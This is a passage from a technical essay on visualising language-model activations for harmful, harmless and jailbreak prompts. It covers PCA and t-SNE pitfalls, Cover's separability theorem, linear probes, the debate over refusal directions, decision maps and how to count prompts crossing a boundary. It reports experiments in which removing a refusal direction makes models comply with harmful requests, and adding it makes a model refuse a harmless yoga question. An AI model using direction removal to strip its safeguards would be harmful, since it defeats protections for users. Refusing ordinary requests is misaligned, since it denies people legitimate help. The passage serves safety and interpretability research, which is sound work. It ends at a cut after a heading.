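The dashed lines that Qian and colleagues fitted to their PCA plots correspond to hyperplanes in this way. For the plots without jailbreak prompts, they used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless versions that GPT-3.5 had written to roughly the same length. They fitted a line to the two plot coordinates with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The line easily separated the two groups in three chat models, so each model has a hyperplane that largely separates these prompts. Prompt length is unlikely to explain the separation, because the two groups averaged 15 and 17 tokens.

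The plot for a fourth model, an "uncensored" one without safety alignment, didn't clearly separate harmful and harmless prompts. Qian and colleagues concluded that this model can't distinguish them. The plot can't support that conclusion, because the two groups could still differ along directions it leaves out.

When Qian and colleagues added jailbreak prompts, they recomputed the PCA axes from all three kinds of prompt and fitted the boundaries with a support vector machine (SVM). Changing the axes changes u and v, so these boundaries correspond to different surfaces from the earlier ones. The paper's defence doesn't use these boundaries. It is a separate classifier that takes in the full last-layer activations of up to eight tokens, so its success is evidence about the full activations, not about the dashed lines. They trained it on about 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless queries from other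 datasets.

### What a line on a t-SNE map stands for

A line drawn on a t-SNE map only sorts the plotted prompts into two groups. t-SNE has no formula linking activations to positions, so the line's equation can't be converted into a boundary in activation space, and no activation corresponds to a point on the line or to any other empty spot on the map. Many surfaces in activation space would split the plotted prompts the same way but classify prompts that weren't in the run differently.

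A dot's distance from the line has no clear meaning either. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025), a review of 136 papers, notes that t-SNE maps don't accurately represent distances between points.

Parametric t-SNE is an exception, because it has a function that assigns any activation a position on the map. A line on its map therefore defines a surface in activation space, though usually a curved one. Decision maps, which colour the whole plane by a classifier's predictions, need an approximate inverse that maps points on the plane back to activation space.

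A gap on an ordinary t-SNE map doesn't show that a hyperplane separates the groups in the original space. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on points that trace two loops in three dimensions, joined like links of a chain. At low perplexities, the map shows two separate loops that a line could divide. But no plane separates the original loops, because any plane with one whole loop on one side also has the space inside that loop on that side, including the part of the other loop that passes through it.

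t-SNE can pull the loops apart because, as Wattenberg and colleagues explain, it transforms different regions of the data in different ways. PCA applies one formula everywhere, so it could never produce a gap between them. At higher perplexities, the t-SNE map does show some connection between the loops.

### A class difference that both plots miss

Overlap on a t-SNE map is no more conclusive than overlap on a PCA plot. Suppose there are 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and each activation has only 11 numbers. Ten describe the prompt's topic, and each has a standard deviation of 5 whether or not the prompt is harmful. The eleventh, the class coordinate, averages +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class.

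Each topic coordinate has a variance of 25. The class coordinate has a variance of 1.04, of which 1 comes from the difference between the classes and 0.04 from the spread within them. That is only 0.4% of the total variance of 251.04, so the first two PCA components will consist almost entirely of topic coordinates, and the harmful and harmless dots will lie on top of one another.

t-SNE uses all 11 coordinates, but only through the distances between prompts. Two prompts differ by an average squared distance of 500 in topic. The class coordinate adds 0.08 if they belong to the same class and 4.08 if they don't. Since the topic part varies by about 224 from pair to pair, the extra 4 has almost no effect on which prompts are neighbours. t-SNE will mix the classes too.

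A threshold at zero on the class coordinate misclassifies about 3 prompts in 10 million, because a prompt lands on the wrong side only if it is more than 5 standard deviations from its class average, toward the other class.

| Method | Result for the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| PCA plot | Classes mixed |
| t-SNE map | Classes mixed |
| Silhouette score in activation space | About 0.004 |
| Share of ten nearest neighbours with the same label | About 53% |
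| Threshold on the class coordinate | About 3 errors in 10 million |

The silhouette score and the neighbour count in the table are rough estimates. They show that these usual checks on a map would also miss the difference, even though both checks use the full activations. Both depend on distances, and every coordinate contributes to those distances, whereas a probe can give the topic coordinates almost no weight.

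Linear methods can also differ from one another. One simple method finds a direction by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. With 500 prompts in each class, the averages will differ by about 2 on the class coordinate, but also by about 0.3 on each topic coordinate by chance. Because the topic coordinates vary so much, these small errors mean that a threshold along the resulting direction would be right on only about 65% of new prompts. A probe that adjusts for the spread within each class, such as linear discriminant analysis, would put nearly all its weight on the class coordinate and do almost as well as the ideal threshold.

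Real activations may be much easier to separate, as they were in Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 data. The example is closer to what we might expect from matched pairs on many topics, where most of the variation is unrelated to harm.

### Why perfect separation needs new prompts

Finding a hyperplane that makes no mistakes on 200 prompts is weak evidence that the model separates harmful from harmless ones, because in 4,096 dimensions such a hyperplane nearly always exists, whatever the labels. To find one, we can set the score w·x + b to +1 for each harmful prompt and −1 for each harmless one. This gives 200 equations in 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights and the constant b. These equations have a solution if the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. More generally, a hyperplane can split n points in general position in any way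 if the space has at least n − 1 dimensions.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also covered larger samples. For n points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

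Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the old points yields two new labellings if one of its separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point reduces the problem by one dimension, so the number of labellings that yield two is the count for the old points in d − 1 dimensions. Three points in a plane have 8 separable labellings and three points on a line have 6, so four points in a plane again have 14.

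According to the formula, the chance that a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate randomly labeled prompts falls from nearly 1 with 7,000 prompts to exactly one half with 8,194, twice the number of adjustable values, and to nearly 0 with 9,500. Nearly all the studies of harmful and harmless prompts use well below 8,194 prompts, so we would know that their prompts were linearly separable without looking at any plot.

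Two groups that no straight line separates on a t-SNE map may still be separable by a hyperplane in the original space. In an example from Wattenberg and colleagues, two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions share the same centre, but one is spread 50 times as widely as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly shows the small group inside the large one, so no line could separate them there. But by a theorem that Cover cites, there is a 99.8% chance that all 75 points of the large group lie on one side of some hyperplane through the centre. Moving that hyperplane slightly towards the large group will very probably separate the two groups. This hyperplane fits those 75 points but doesn't help predict which side another point from the large group would fall on, and with 1,000 points in that group, such a separation would be practically impossible.

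Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the old points by class put the new one on different sides. With 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, every new prompt in general position is ambiguous. If the labels are random, cutting the share of ambiguous prompts to 10% takes about 11 times as many prompts as dimensions, or some 45,000. Cover points out that the calculation ignores how points of the same class tend to bunch together and how training tends to put the boundary midway between the classes, both of which help in practice.

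37steps, a website about pattern recognition, advises against training a classifier with more dimensions than training points, because people can't expect it to generalize. That advice would rule out most probes, yet many classify new prompts from the same datasets very well. The better rule is to ignore accuracy on the training prompts and report accuracy on prompts the probe hasn't seen.

To test their classifiers with random labels, Zhou and colleagues shuffled 500 harmless prompts, labelled half of them 0 and half 1, and trained a linear SVM and a small neural network on the activations. For most models, accuracy on held-out prompts averaged about 50%. This doesn't support their conclusion that the classifiers "cannot overfit these data" despite the many dimensions, because a hyperplane can fit any labels on as few as 350 training prompts, and a classifier that had memorized random labels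 would also score 50% on new prompts. The test does show that having thousands of dimensions doesn't by itself raise held-out accuracy.

The exceptions were the Mistral and Llama 3 models in chat format, which averaged about 66%. Zhou and colleagues speculate that a difference in the models' attention mechanism may be responsible. No feature of a model should help predict labels assigned at random, so a flaw in the experiment, such as unequal class sizes, seems more likely.

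### The same models under t-SNE and a probe

Zhou and colleagues also applied t-SNE and classifiers to harmful and harmless prompts in the same models. In most models, t-SNE clearly separated the two kinds only after eight or nine layers. The classifiers were close to 80% accurate after the first layer and passed 95% within a few layers.

They also gave the classifiers a harder task, sorting prompts as harmless, harmful or jailbreak. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table shows the results for two chat models, with layers numbered from 0.

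| Layer | Llama 2 7B, linear SVM | Llama 2 7B, neural network | Mistral 7B, linear SVM | Mistral 7B, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 31.3% | 32.9% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| 0 | 85.3% | 97.1% | 39.1% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 97.1% | 62.4% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 98.2% | 88.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

By layer 5, a linear classifier could sort all three kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but t-SNE maps of that layer generally didn't yet show a clear boundary between two of them. A reader who relied on the maps would place the start of the separation several layers too late.

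The poor accuracy before layer 0, in the top row, shows little about whether the classifiers can overfit, though Zhou and colleagues take it as further proof that they can't. In chat format every prompt ends with the same marker token, and before layer 0 that token's activation contains nothing from the rest of the text. All the prompts therefore have the same activation, and no classifier could tell them apart. This would explain why the scores in that row are the same for both models.

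For base models, which haven't had safety training, t-SNE and the classifiers lead to opposite conclusions. t-SNE separated the prompts poorly, which suggests that safety training creates the distinction. The classifiers did about as well as on the chat models, which suggests that the distinction already existed. The classifiers are the better evidence, because a t-SNE map can easily miss a difference that they detect, and their high accuracy on held-out prompts is hard to explain unless the activations differ. Safety training may have made an existing difference large enough to affect which prompts were neighbours.

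However, the classifiers could have learned to recognize where a prompt came from rather than whether it was harmful. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, while the harmless ones were written by two other language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. When Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of the two models had written a harmless prompt, accuracy averaged 94% to 97% across layers, even though the topics were very similar. Claude's prompts were longer, at about 14 tokens against 10, but the researchers couldn't establish whether length was the reason.

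### The dispute over whether refusal is linear

Some researchers have used plots to argue about the form refusal takes inside a model. The debate began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed candidate directions as differences between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then chose one by testing how it affected the model's answers.

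When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

These experiments are strong evidence that the models use the direction, since changing it changed their behaviour. Noisy averages are also an unlikely explanation, because a direction made up mostly of chance differences would be unlikely to control refusal so reliably. But the experiments don't show that this is the only such direction, or that the behavioural boundary is flat. Pushing an activation far enough in one direction could also carry it across a curved boundary.

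In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) dispute the single-direction account and call refusal "inherently nonlinear". They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six models with 0.3 to 3.2 billion parameters and plotted the last-token activations with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, a newer nonlinear method with a similar purpose to t-SNE. The two groups were more clearly separated with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Some maps also showed smaller clusters among the harmful instructions.

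They measured the separation with the generalized discrimination value (GDV). For a two-dimensional plot, it is calculated as follows:

1. Rescale each coordinate to have a standard deviation of one half.
2. Find the average distance between dots in the same group and the average distance between dots in different groups.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and divide by √2.

A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. The table gives the range of the best scores for the six models.

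| Method | Best score for each model |
|---|---|
| PCA | −0.40 to −0.51 |
| t-SNE | −0.60 to −0.73 |
| UMAP | −0.65 to −0.89 |

A PCA plot can have a weak score even when a straight line separates the harmful dots from the harmless ones. For example, the harmful dots might form a thin vertical stripe on the left and the harmless dots another on the right, with normally distributed heights. A vertical line would separate them perfectly. After rescaling, dots in the same stripe are 0.56 apart on average and dots in different stripes are 1.20 apart, so the score is (0.56 − 1.20)/√2 = −0.45. This is typical of the PCA scores that Hildebrandt and colleagues found.

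Rotating the plot can also change the score. Two tight clusters side by side can score −0.45, because the rescaling stretches their tiny vertical spread until it equals the horizontal spread. After a 45-degree rotation, the same clusters score −1. A PCA plot can't contain two tight clusters on a diagonal, since its coordinates are uncorrelated. A t-SNE or UMAP map can, so the GDV may give these methods better scores for a reason unrelated to the model.

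Clearer separation on a t-SNE map than on a PCA plot would not imply a curved boundary. The map can exaggerate clusters, as Bergam and colleagues proved, and it uses all directions in activation space, while a PCA plot shows only two. In Arora and colleagues' example, only t-SNE separated the ten clouds of points. Those clouds were round, and the best boundary between two round clouds of equal size is flat.

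Two further choices weaken the argument. The labels came from the datasets, with harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful ones from a collection designed for attacking models, so the plots compare two sources and don't show which prompts the models refused. Each method's score also comes from the layer where it did best, and that layer differs between methods. For the larger Qwen2 model, it was the 4th for PCA, the 2nd for t-SNE and the 18th for UMAP.

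One direct test is to train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the full activations and compare their accuracy on new prompts. Clearly higher accuracy from the nonlinear one would be evidence of a curved boundary between the classes. The table from Zhou and colleagues includes such a comparison. At layer 0 of the Mistral model, the neural network scored 97.8% and the linear SVM 39.1%, but by layer 5 they were equal, and the neural network had no advantage in the later layers shown. The early difference could reflect a curved boundary, or it could come from the SVM's default settings, which limit how closely it fits the data and work badly if the activations are very small numbers.

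Even that test would show only how the prompts are arranged. To learn what makes a model refuse, researchers have to change its activations and observe its answers, as Arditi and colleagues did.

### More than one refusal direction

Later experiments of this kind support part of what Hildebrandt and colleagues concluded, namely that refusal involves more than one dimension. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimizing their effect on the model's answers instead of subtracting averages. They found several directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and also cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone consists of every mixture of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more.

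Wollschläger and colleagues warn that two directions at right angles may still affect each other. A model's layers transform activations nonlinearly, so removing one direction can change how strongly a later layer expresses another. The researchers therefore looked for directions that don't affect each other when removed, and found several that still controlled refusal. Geometry alone, whether on a plot or in the full activation space, couldn't have established that these directions were independent.

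This is consistent with the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, who found one direction that controls refusal but didn't need it to be the only one. Having several directions also doesn't make refusal nonlinear. A model could add up its scores along five directions and refuse when the total passed a threshold, and its boundary would still be a hyperplane. The cones are therefore evidence mainly that refusal is multidimensional, rather than that it is nonlinear. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, adds that the single-direction result was initially demonstrated only in English.

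In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model can't perform and questions that treat it as human. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't. On a Gemma model, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

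Averages over 32 prompts are noisy, and the noise would lower the cosines even if the true directions were the same. Joad and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with separate samples from the same category wherever they had enough prompts. The cosines also follow a sensible pattern, since the directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or tasks the model can't do.

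Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, which Joad and colleagues compare to a single control knob. The model refused more harmful requests and, at about the same rate, more harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to cite a policy, while others led it to ask for clarification or change the subject.

Removing a direction gave a different result from adding one. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. Experiments that only add a direction could therefore make refusal look simpler than it is.

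If several directions contribute to refusal, a jailbreak prompt may look harmful along one and harmless along another. Whether it has crossed "the boundary" then depends on which direction the researcher measures.

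## Plots that show a classifier's own boundary

To show a boundary, a researcher can train a probe and then choose axes on which the probe's boundary is visible. This avoids the main problem with drawing a line on a t-SNE map, which is that the line corresponds to no particular surface in activation space.

### The probe's score as an axis

A linear probe has weights w and a constant b. In a probe-axis plot, the horizontal axis shows each prompt's signed distance from the probe's hyperplane:

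s = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖

Here x is the activation and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probe boundary is the vertical line s = 0, and the probe classifies exactly the prompts to the right of it as harmful. For a line on a PCA plot, w has to be a linear combination of the two plotted components, whereas a probe's w can point in any direction in activation space.

The vertical axis can be any direction at right angles to w. A sensible choice is the direction in which the prompts differ most apart from their differences along w. To find it, the researcher removes the part of each activation that lies along w,

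r = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w,

and runs PCA on what remains. The first component, v, is at right angles to w, and the vertical coordinate is v·x.

Suppose again that each activation has only three numbers, and that w = (2, 1, 2), b = −3 and v = (1/3, 2/3, −2/3). The length of w is 3.

| Activation | w·x + b | Horizontal (s) | Vertical (v·x) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 6 | 2 | 2 | Harmful |
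| (6, −1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 2 | Harmful |
| (1, 0, −1) | −3 | −1 | 1 | Harmless |

The first two activations appear as the same dot because they differ only in the direction the plot leaves out. That direction has no effect on the probe, so each prompt appears on the side of the line that matches the probe's classification.

Many programs rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 before they train a probe. The probe's weights then apply only to rescaled activations, so a researcher who multiplies them by the original activations will get the wrong distances.

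*NeuroBreak*, a program for studying how jailbreak prompts affect a model, includes a plot of this kind called a "probing projection". Its developers trained a probe for each layer on 3,600 prompts and checked it on another 400. Accuracy ranged from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones. They then plotted jailbreak prompts from neither set, coloured red if the attack succeeded and blue if it failed. The line shows the probe's prediction and the colours show the model's behaviour, so a reader can see where the two disagree.

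Users of the program can also switch off some of the model's neurons and watch the dots move. In one case study, a security researcher switched off neurons that seemed to contribute to harmful output in layer 32 of a Llama 3 model. The dots moved farther from the boundary, which suggested that the model had become safer. But when he switched off neurons of the same type in every layer, the share of attacks the model resisted fell from about 60% to 50%. The results don't contradict each other, because the two interventions were different, but they show why users need to check a shift on the plot against the model's answers.

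### Plotting prompts the probe has not seen

A probe-axis plot of the training prompts can show a wide gap even when the labels are unrelated to the activations, because a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can nearly always separate 200 prompts, whatever their labels. Suppose the activations are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher labels half the prompts "harmful" at random. If the probe scores every "harmful" point +1 and every "harmless" point −1 using the smallest possible weights, ‖w‖ will be about 0.23. The training points will then form two vertical stripes, each about 4.4 units from the boundary, while new points with either label will scatter around the boundary with a standard deviation of 1.

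Most training methods limit how closely a probe fits its data, so real plots are usually less extreme. The figure should still show only held-out prompts, or give the training prompts a different symbol. If there are too few prompts to hold any back, the researcher can divide them into five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four. The plot then combines five slightly different boundaries, which the caption should mention.

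Held-out prompts can also be too similar to the training prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, studied whether probes can recognize instructions that would be dangerous for a household robot to carry out. They built 10,000 instructions by phrasing 650 combinations of an object and a place in several ways. The danger depended on the combination, so a classifier based on word frequencies did no better than chance.

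With a random split into training and test prompts, a probe on a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.905. But a second probe reached 0.735 on labels with no physical meaning, because it could memorize each combination's label and recognize the combination in other wordings. When the researchers kept all wordings of a combination on the same side of the split, the AUROC fell to 0.718 for the real labels and 0.398 for the meaningless ones. The second figure is below 0.5 because they had balanced the labels for each object and place, so holding out a "dangerous" combination left mostly "safe" ones with the same object for training. A probe-axis plot based on the random split would have greatly exaggerated how well the probe worked on new combinations.

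### A plane with two meaningful directions

A researcher with two directions of interest can use one for each axis, as Wang and colleagues did with another set of 600 robot instructions. 300 were safe, 113 were obviously dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain", and 187 described a dangerous act in ordinary words, such as "microwave an egg". The paper calls the last two groups textual and physical jailbreaks, though nobody had rewritten these instructions to get past a model's refusals.

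For each dangerous group, the researchers subtracted the average safe activation from the group's average activation at layer 27 of the Qwen model. This gave a textual direction and a physical direction. They then compared how many instructions a classifier got wrong with one direction or both:

| Information used | Errors out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Textual direction | 163 |
| Physical direction | 159 |
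| Both directions | 148 |
| Word frequencies, without the model | about 121 |
| Full activation | about 83 |

A classifier using both directions made only 11 fewer errors than one using the physical direction alone, and it still did worse than one using word frequencies. Most of the useful information in the activations must therefore lie outside this plane. The figure's caption attributes the combined boundary to PRISM, the paper's probe, but PRISM uses the full activation and makes far fewer errors. The line in the figure must come from a simpler classifier that uses only the two plotted coordinates.

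PRISM's own boundary would be a line on this plot only if its weights were a combination of the two directions. Another figure in the paper avoids the problem by marking which instructions PRISM blocked. At a fairly strict setting, PRISM blocked 108 of the 113 textual cases, 159 of the 187 physical ones and 47 of the 300 safe ones.

The paper's probes are better evidence than its plot that the two kinds of danger differ inside the model. A probe trained on safe and textual instructions caught only 19.8% of the physical ones. The weights of the textual and physical probes were about 76 degrees apart, compared with an average of 60 degrees for 200 random splits of the dangerous instructions. But the researchers sorted the instructions with a list of 25 keywords, including "drop" and "break", so the textual group shares vocabulary in a way that a random group doesn't. This could account for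 part of the larger angle.

Plotting two directions at right angles distorts distances if the directions aren't at right angles in activation space. The textual and physical directions are 49 degrees apart. If an activation moves one unit along the textual direction, its dot moves one unit horizontally and 0.65 units vertically, or 1.2 units in all. A straight line on the plot still corresponds to a hyperplane, but a dot's distance from the line doesn't equal the activation's distance from the hyperplane. The researcher can correct this by removing the part of the second direction that lies along the first.

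For jailbreak prompts, the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues tested are a natural choice of axes, especially in Llama 2, where they are nearly at right angles. Each dot would combine two activations from the same prompt, one from the end of the request and one from the end of the whole input. A prompt that the model represents as harmful but doesn't refuse would score high on the harmfulness axis and low on the refusal axis, which a single probe score can't show.

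### Colouring the whole plane

The boundary of a nonlinear probe can curve through all 4,096 dimensions, so generally no pair of axes will show it as a line. A decision map shows part of such a boundary by colouring the background of a plot. For every pixel, a program constructs a point in the original space, a step called inverse projection, then runs the classifier on it and colours the pixel by the predicted class.

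Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, developed a well-known version for image classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. Place the data on a plane with a variant of UMAP that takes the classifier into account. The program divides the straight line between two data points into short steps. For each step, it adds 65% of the ordinary distance and 35% of a measure of how much the classifier's predicted probabilities change.
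2. Lay a fine grid over the plane and construct a high-dimensional point for each grid position. This point is a weighted average of reference points, one for each data point, with more weight on those whose dots are nearby. The program adjusts the reference points so that the position of each dot leads back approximately to the original data point.
3. Run the classifier on all the constructed points.
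4. Colour each position by the predicted class, with a stronger colour where the classifier is more certain.

Suppose the points in each of two pairs are 1 unit apart, but only the line between the second pair crosses from a confident "harmless" to a confident "harmful". The distance is 0.65 for the first pair and, with very small steps, about 1.04 for the second. Pairs on opposite sides of the boundary therefore tend to end up farther apart on the map. If activations are dozens of units apart, the ordinary distance would outweigh this effect unless the researcher rescaled it or gave it much less weight.

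Schulz and colleagues tested the method on 300 photographs in ten classes. They predicted the network's label for each photograph from its five nearest neighbours on the map and were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% for ordinary UMAP. The map therefore reflects the classifier well, but its clusters are not evidence of clusters in the data, because the classifier helped to create them.

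They also compared the classifier's label for each photograph with its label for the point constructed from the photograph's position on the map. The two labels agreed for 99.5% of the photographs used to fit the inverse projection and 83.3% of the others, so the background is less reliable away from the dots, where a reader would look for the boundary. Computing the distances for one map took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer, and the time grows with the square of the number of data points. The paper proposes text as a further application but doesn't test it.

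A researcher who already has a t-SNE map can add a background showing the classifier's boundary. In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to reconstruct a data point from its two coordinates on the map. This works for any projection method, including t-SNE, and the network can produce a data point for every pixel. They trained it on 5,250 to 42,000 examples, but most studies of harmful prompts have a few hundred. With so few, the network might produce activations unlike any the language model computes.

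### What a decision map leaves out

Wang and Telea examined which part of the original space the pixels come from in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. They trained six classifiers on three-dimensional flower measurements so that they could draw both the true boundary and the points behind the pixels. With all three mapping methods, the points formed a thin, curved sheet. The boundary on the map was the curve where this sheet cut through the true boundary, and the map showed nothing about the rest of the space. For example, one region of a decision-tree classifier consisted of two separate blocks, but only one of the three maps showed two.

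The same was true in higher dimensions. For images of handwritten digits, Wang and Telea needed about 53 directions to account for 95% of the variation among neighbouring data points. For the points behind neighbouring pixels, they needed two directions almost everywhere with two of the methods and an average of 2.2 with DeepView. A higher-resolution map doesn't help, because the extra pixels only fill in the same sheet.

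The background colour under a dot can differ from the classifier's prediction for that prompt. Suppose a plot for the three-number probe from earlier shows only the first two numbers, and the inverse projection sets the third to zero. The activation (1, 0, 2) has a score of 3, so the probe classifies it as harmful. But the pixel under its dot stands for (1, 0, 0), which has a score of −1, so the background there is the colour for harmless. A decision map should therefore mark the classifier's actual prediction for each prompt and report how often it matches the background.

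The sheet's shape also affects the boundary's shape. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea compared six inverse projections and found that some sheets were crumpled. A flat boundary cuts a crumpled sheet along a jagged curve, so DeepView made even the boundary of logistic regression, a linear classifier, look complicated. A curved boundary on a decision map is therefore not evidence that refusal is nonlinear. Wang and Telea recommend smoother methods, although these produce sheets that lie farther from the data points. They also note that no method is designed to place its sheet near the true boundary. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* found no method that was consistently best.

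*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) makes the sheet movable. It describes each data point by its position on the map and 16 further numbers that capture information the projection lost. A neural network reconstructs the full data point from both. The user selects a place on the map and a target data point, then moves a slider that shifts the 16 numbers towards the target's. The sheet bends towards the target, and the map's colours change to show the classifier's predictions at the sheet's new position.

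Moving the sheet lets the user explore a region of about three dimensions instead of two, which is still a tiny part of a 4,096-dimensional space. The method also can't go beyond mixtures of the existing data. Its decision maps so far show a classifier of artificial three-dimensional points, and most of the other tests used images. A user can see that a reconstructed dog has begun to smile, but can't read a change that easily from a list of 4,096 activation values. The LCIP paper acknowledges that control is less intuitive for abstract data.

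A researcher who only wants to know how the classifier labels the space between two prompts can run it along the straight line between their activations. If a harmful request is 4 units on the harmful side of a linear probe's boundary and its jailbreak version is 1 unit on the harmless side, the line crosses the boundary 80% of the way from the request to the jailbreak. For a nonlinear probe, the researcher can test 100 points on the line. This method needs no inverse projection, but real prompts may not produce the activations in between.

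### Choosing between them

A histogram of probe scores is simpler than any of these plots and often more useful. The researcher divides the signed distances into intervals and counts the harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts in each, with the boundary at zero. The histogram shows everything that affects a linear probe's prediction. It also stays readable with 5,000 prompts, when the dots on a scatterplot would cover one another.

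| Plot | What it shows | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of scores | Errors, overlap and prompts near the boundary | All differences that don't affect the score | Nearly always |
| Probe-axis plot | The same, plus the largest remaining variation | Every other direction | When there may be subgroups |
| Two-direction plane | How two properties combine | Information outside the plane | When experiments support the meaning of both directions |
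| Decision map | One slice through a classifier's regions | The rest of the space | When the classifier is nonlinear and its regions matter |

The vertical axis of a probe-axis plot is worth adding if it might help explain a pattern in the histogram. Suppose the jailbreak prompts have two peaks, at −2 and 3. If the two groups are also far apart vertically, they probably differ in something besides the probe's score, such as topic or format, and the researcher can read a few prompts from each to find out what.

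To compare many layers, *NeuroBreak* summarizes the probe's outputs at each layer by their median, quartiles and extremes, and joins these into bands across the layers. Successful and unsuccessful attacks have separate bands, so a reader can see roughly where they diverge. Probabilities are better than distances for this comparison because a distance of 2 may be large in one layer and small in another.

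A histogram also works for nonlinear probes. The score is no longer a distance, but zero still marks the boundary if the score is the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is harmful. A decision map is worth the extra effort mainly when the researcher needs to see how the regions fit together, for example whether a small harmless region lies inside a harmful one. She should confirm this by running the classifier on real prompts from that region.

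## Measuring what share of prompts crosses a boundary

A histogram of probe scores already contains the crossing fraction, because it shows how many jailbreak prompts lie on each side of zero. Let s(x) be a boundary's score for a prompt with activation x, positive on the harmful side and negative on the harmless side. For n jailbreak prompts with activations x′₁ to x′ₙ, the crossing fraction is

C = (number of prompts with s(x′ᵢ) < 0) / n

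For a line on a plot, s depends on a dot's two coordinates instead of the full activation.

The name suggests movement, but the formula uses only the final positions. Some of the original requests may have been on the harmless side from the start. A paired version leaves these out by comparing each jailbreak prompt with the request it came from, whose activation is xᵢ:

C(paired) = (number of pairs with s(xᵢ) > 0 and s(x′ᵢ) < 0) / (number of pairs with s(xᵢ) > 0)

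Suppose that 100 requests and their jailbreak versions fall as follows:

| | Jailbreak version on the harmful side | Jailbreak version on the harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Original on the harmful side | 52 | 28 |
| Original on the harmless side | 8 | 12 |

The simple crossing fraction is 40%, but 12 of those 40 prompts started on the harmless side, so they did not cross. Of the 80 prompts that started on the harmful side, 28 crossed, so the paired fraction is 35%. Another 8 prompts crossed from the harmless side to the harmful side. McNemar's test compares the 28 with the 8. If crossings in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 800 times.

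Even the paired fraction may include prompts that started so close to the boundary that any rewording would have moved them across. A researcher can estimate how many by paraphrasing the original requests in ways not meant to make the model answer, then counting how often a paraphrase crosses the boundary.

### Reading the fraction off a t-SNE map

Papers with t-SNE maps usually describe the dots in words and rarely give a percentage read from them. *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, describes two groups as becoming "more intermixed" after a change to the model, and uses arrows to compare the direction in which jailbreak prompts moved with the direction from harmless to harmful prompts. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) comes closest to giving a count, reporting that no jailbreak prompt of one type fell inside either the harmful or the harmless cluster. Its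 map uses 15 summary numbers per prompt instead of full activations, and the paper tests its detector separately.

Anyone who wants to count the dots that cross a boundary has to choose a line first. Suppose the harmful dots end at −5 on the horizontal axis and the harmless dots begin at 5. Every vertical line between them separates the original prompts perfectly. If 25 of 100 jailbreak dots lie beyond 5 and another 30 lie in the gap, the share that crosses can be anything from 25% to 55%, depending on the line. Fitting the line with a classifier makes the choice repeatable, but another classifier may put the line elsewhere in the gap.

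The share of prompts that crosses the boundary also depends on the random seed, on which other prompts are in the map and on where t-SNE places outliers. A researcher could make 30 maps, fit a line to each by the same rule and report the lowest and highest shares. If they range from 20% to 70%, no single figure from those maps is worth quoting. A narrow range would show only that the result is repeatable.

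### Sampling error and the boundary's own errors

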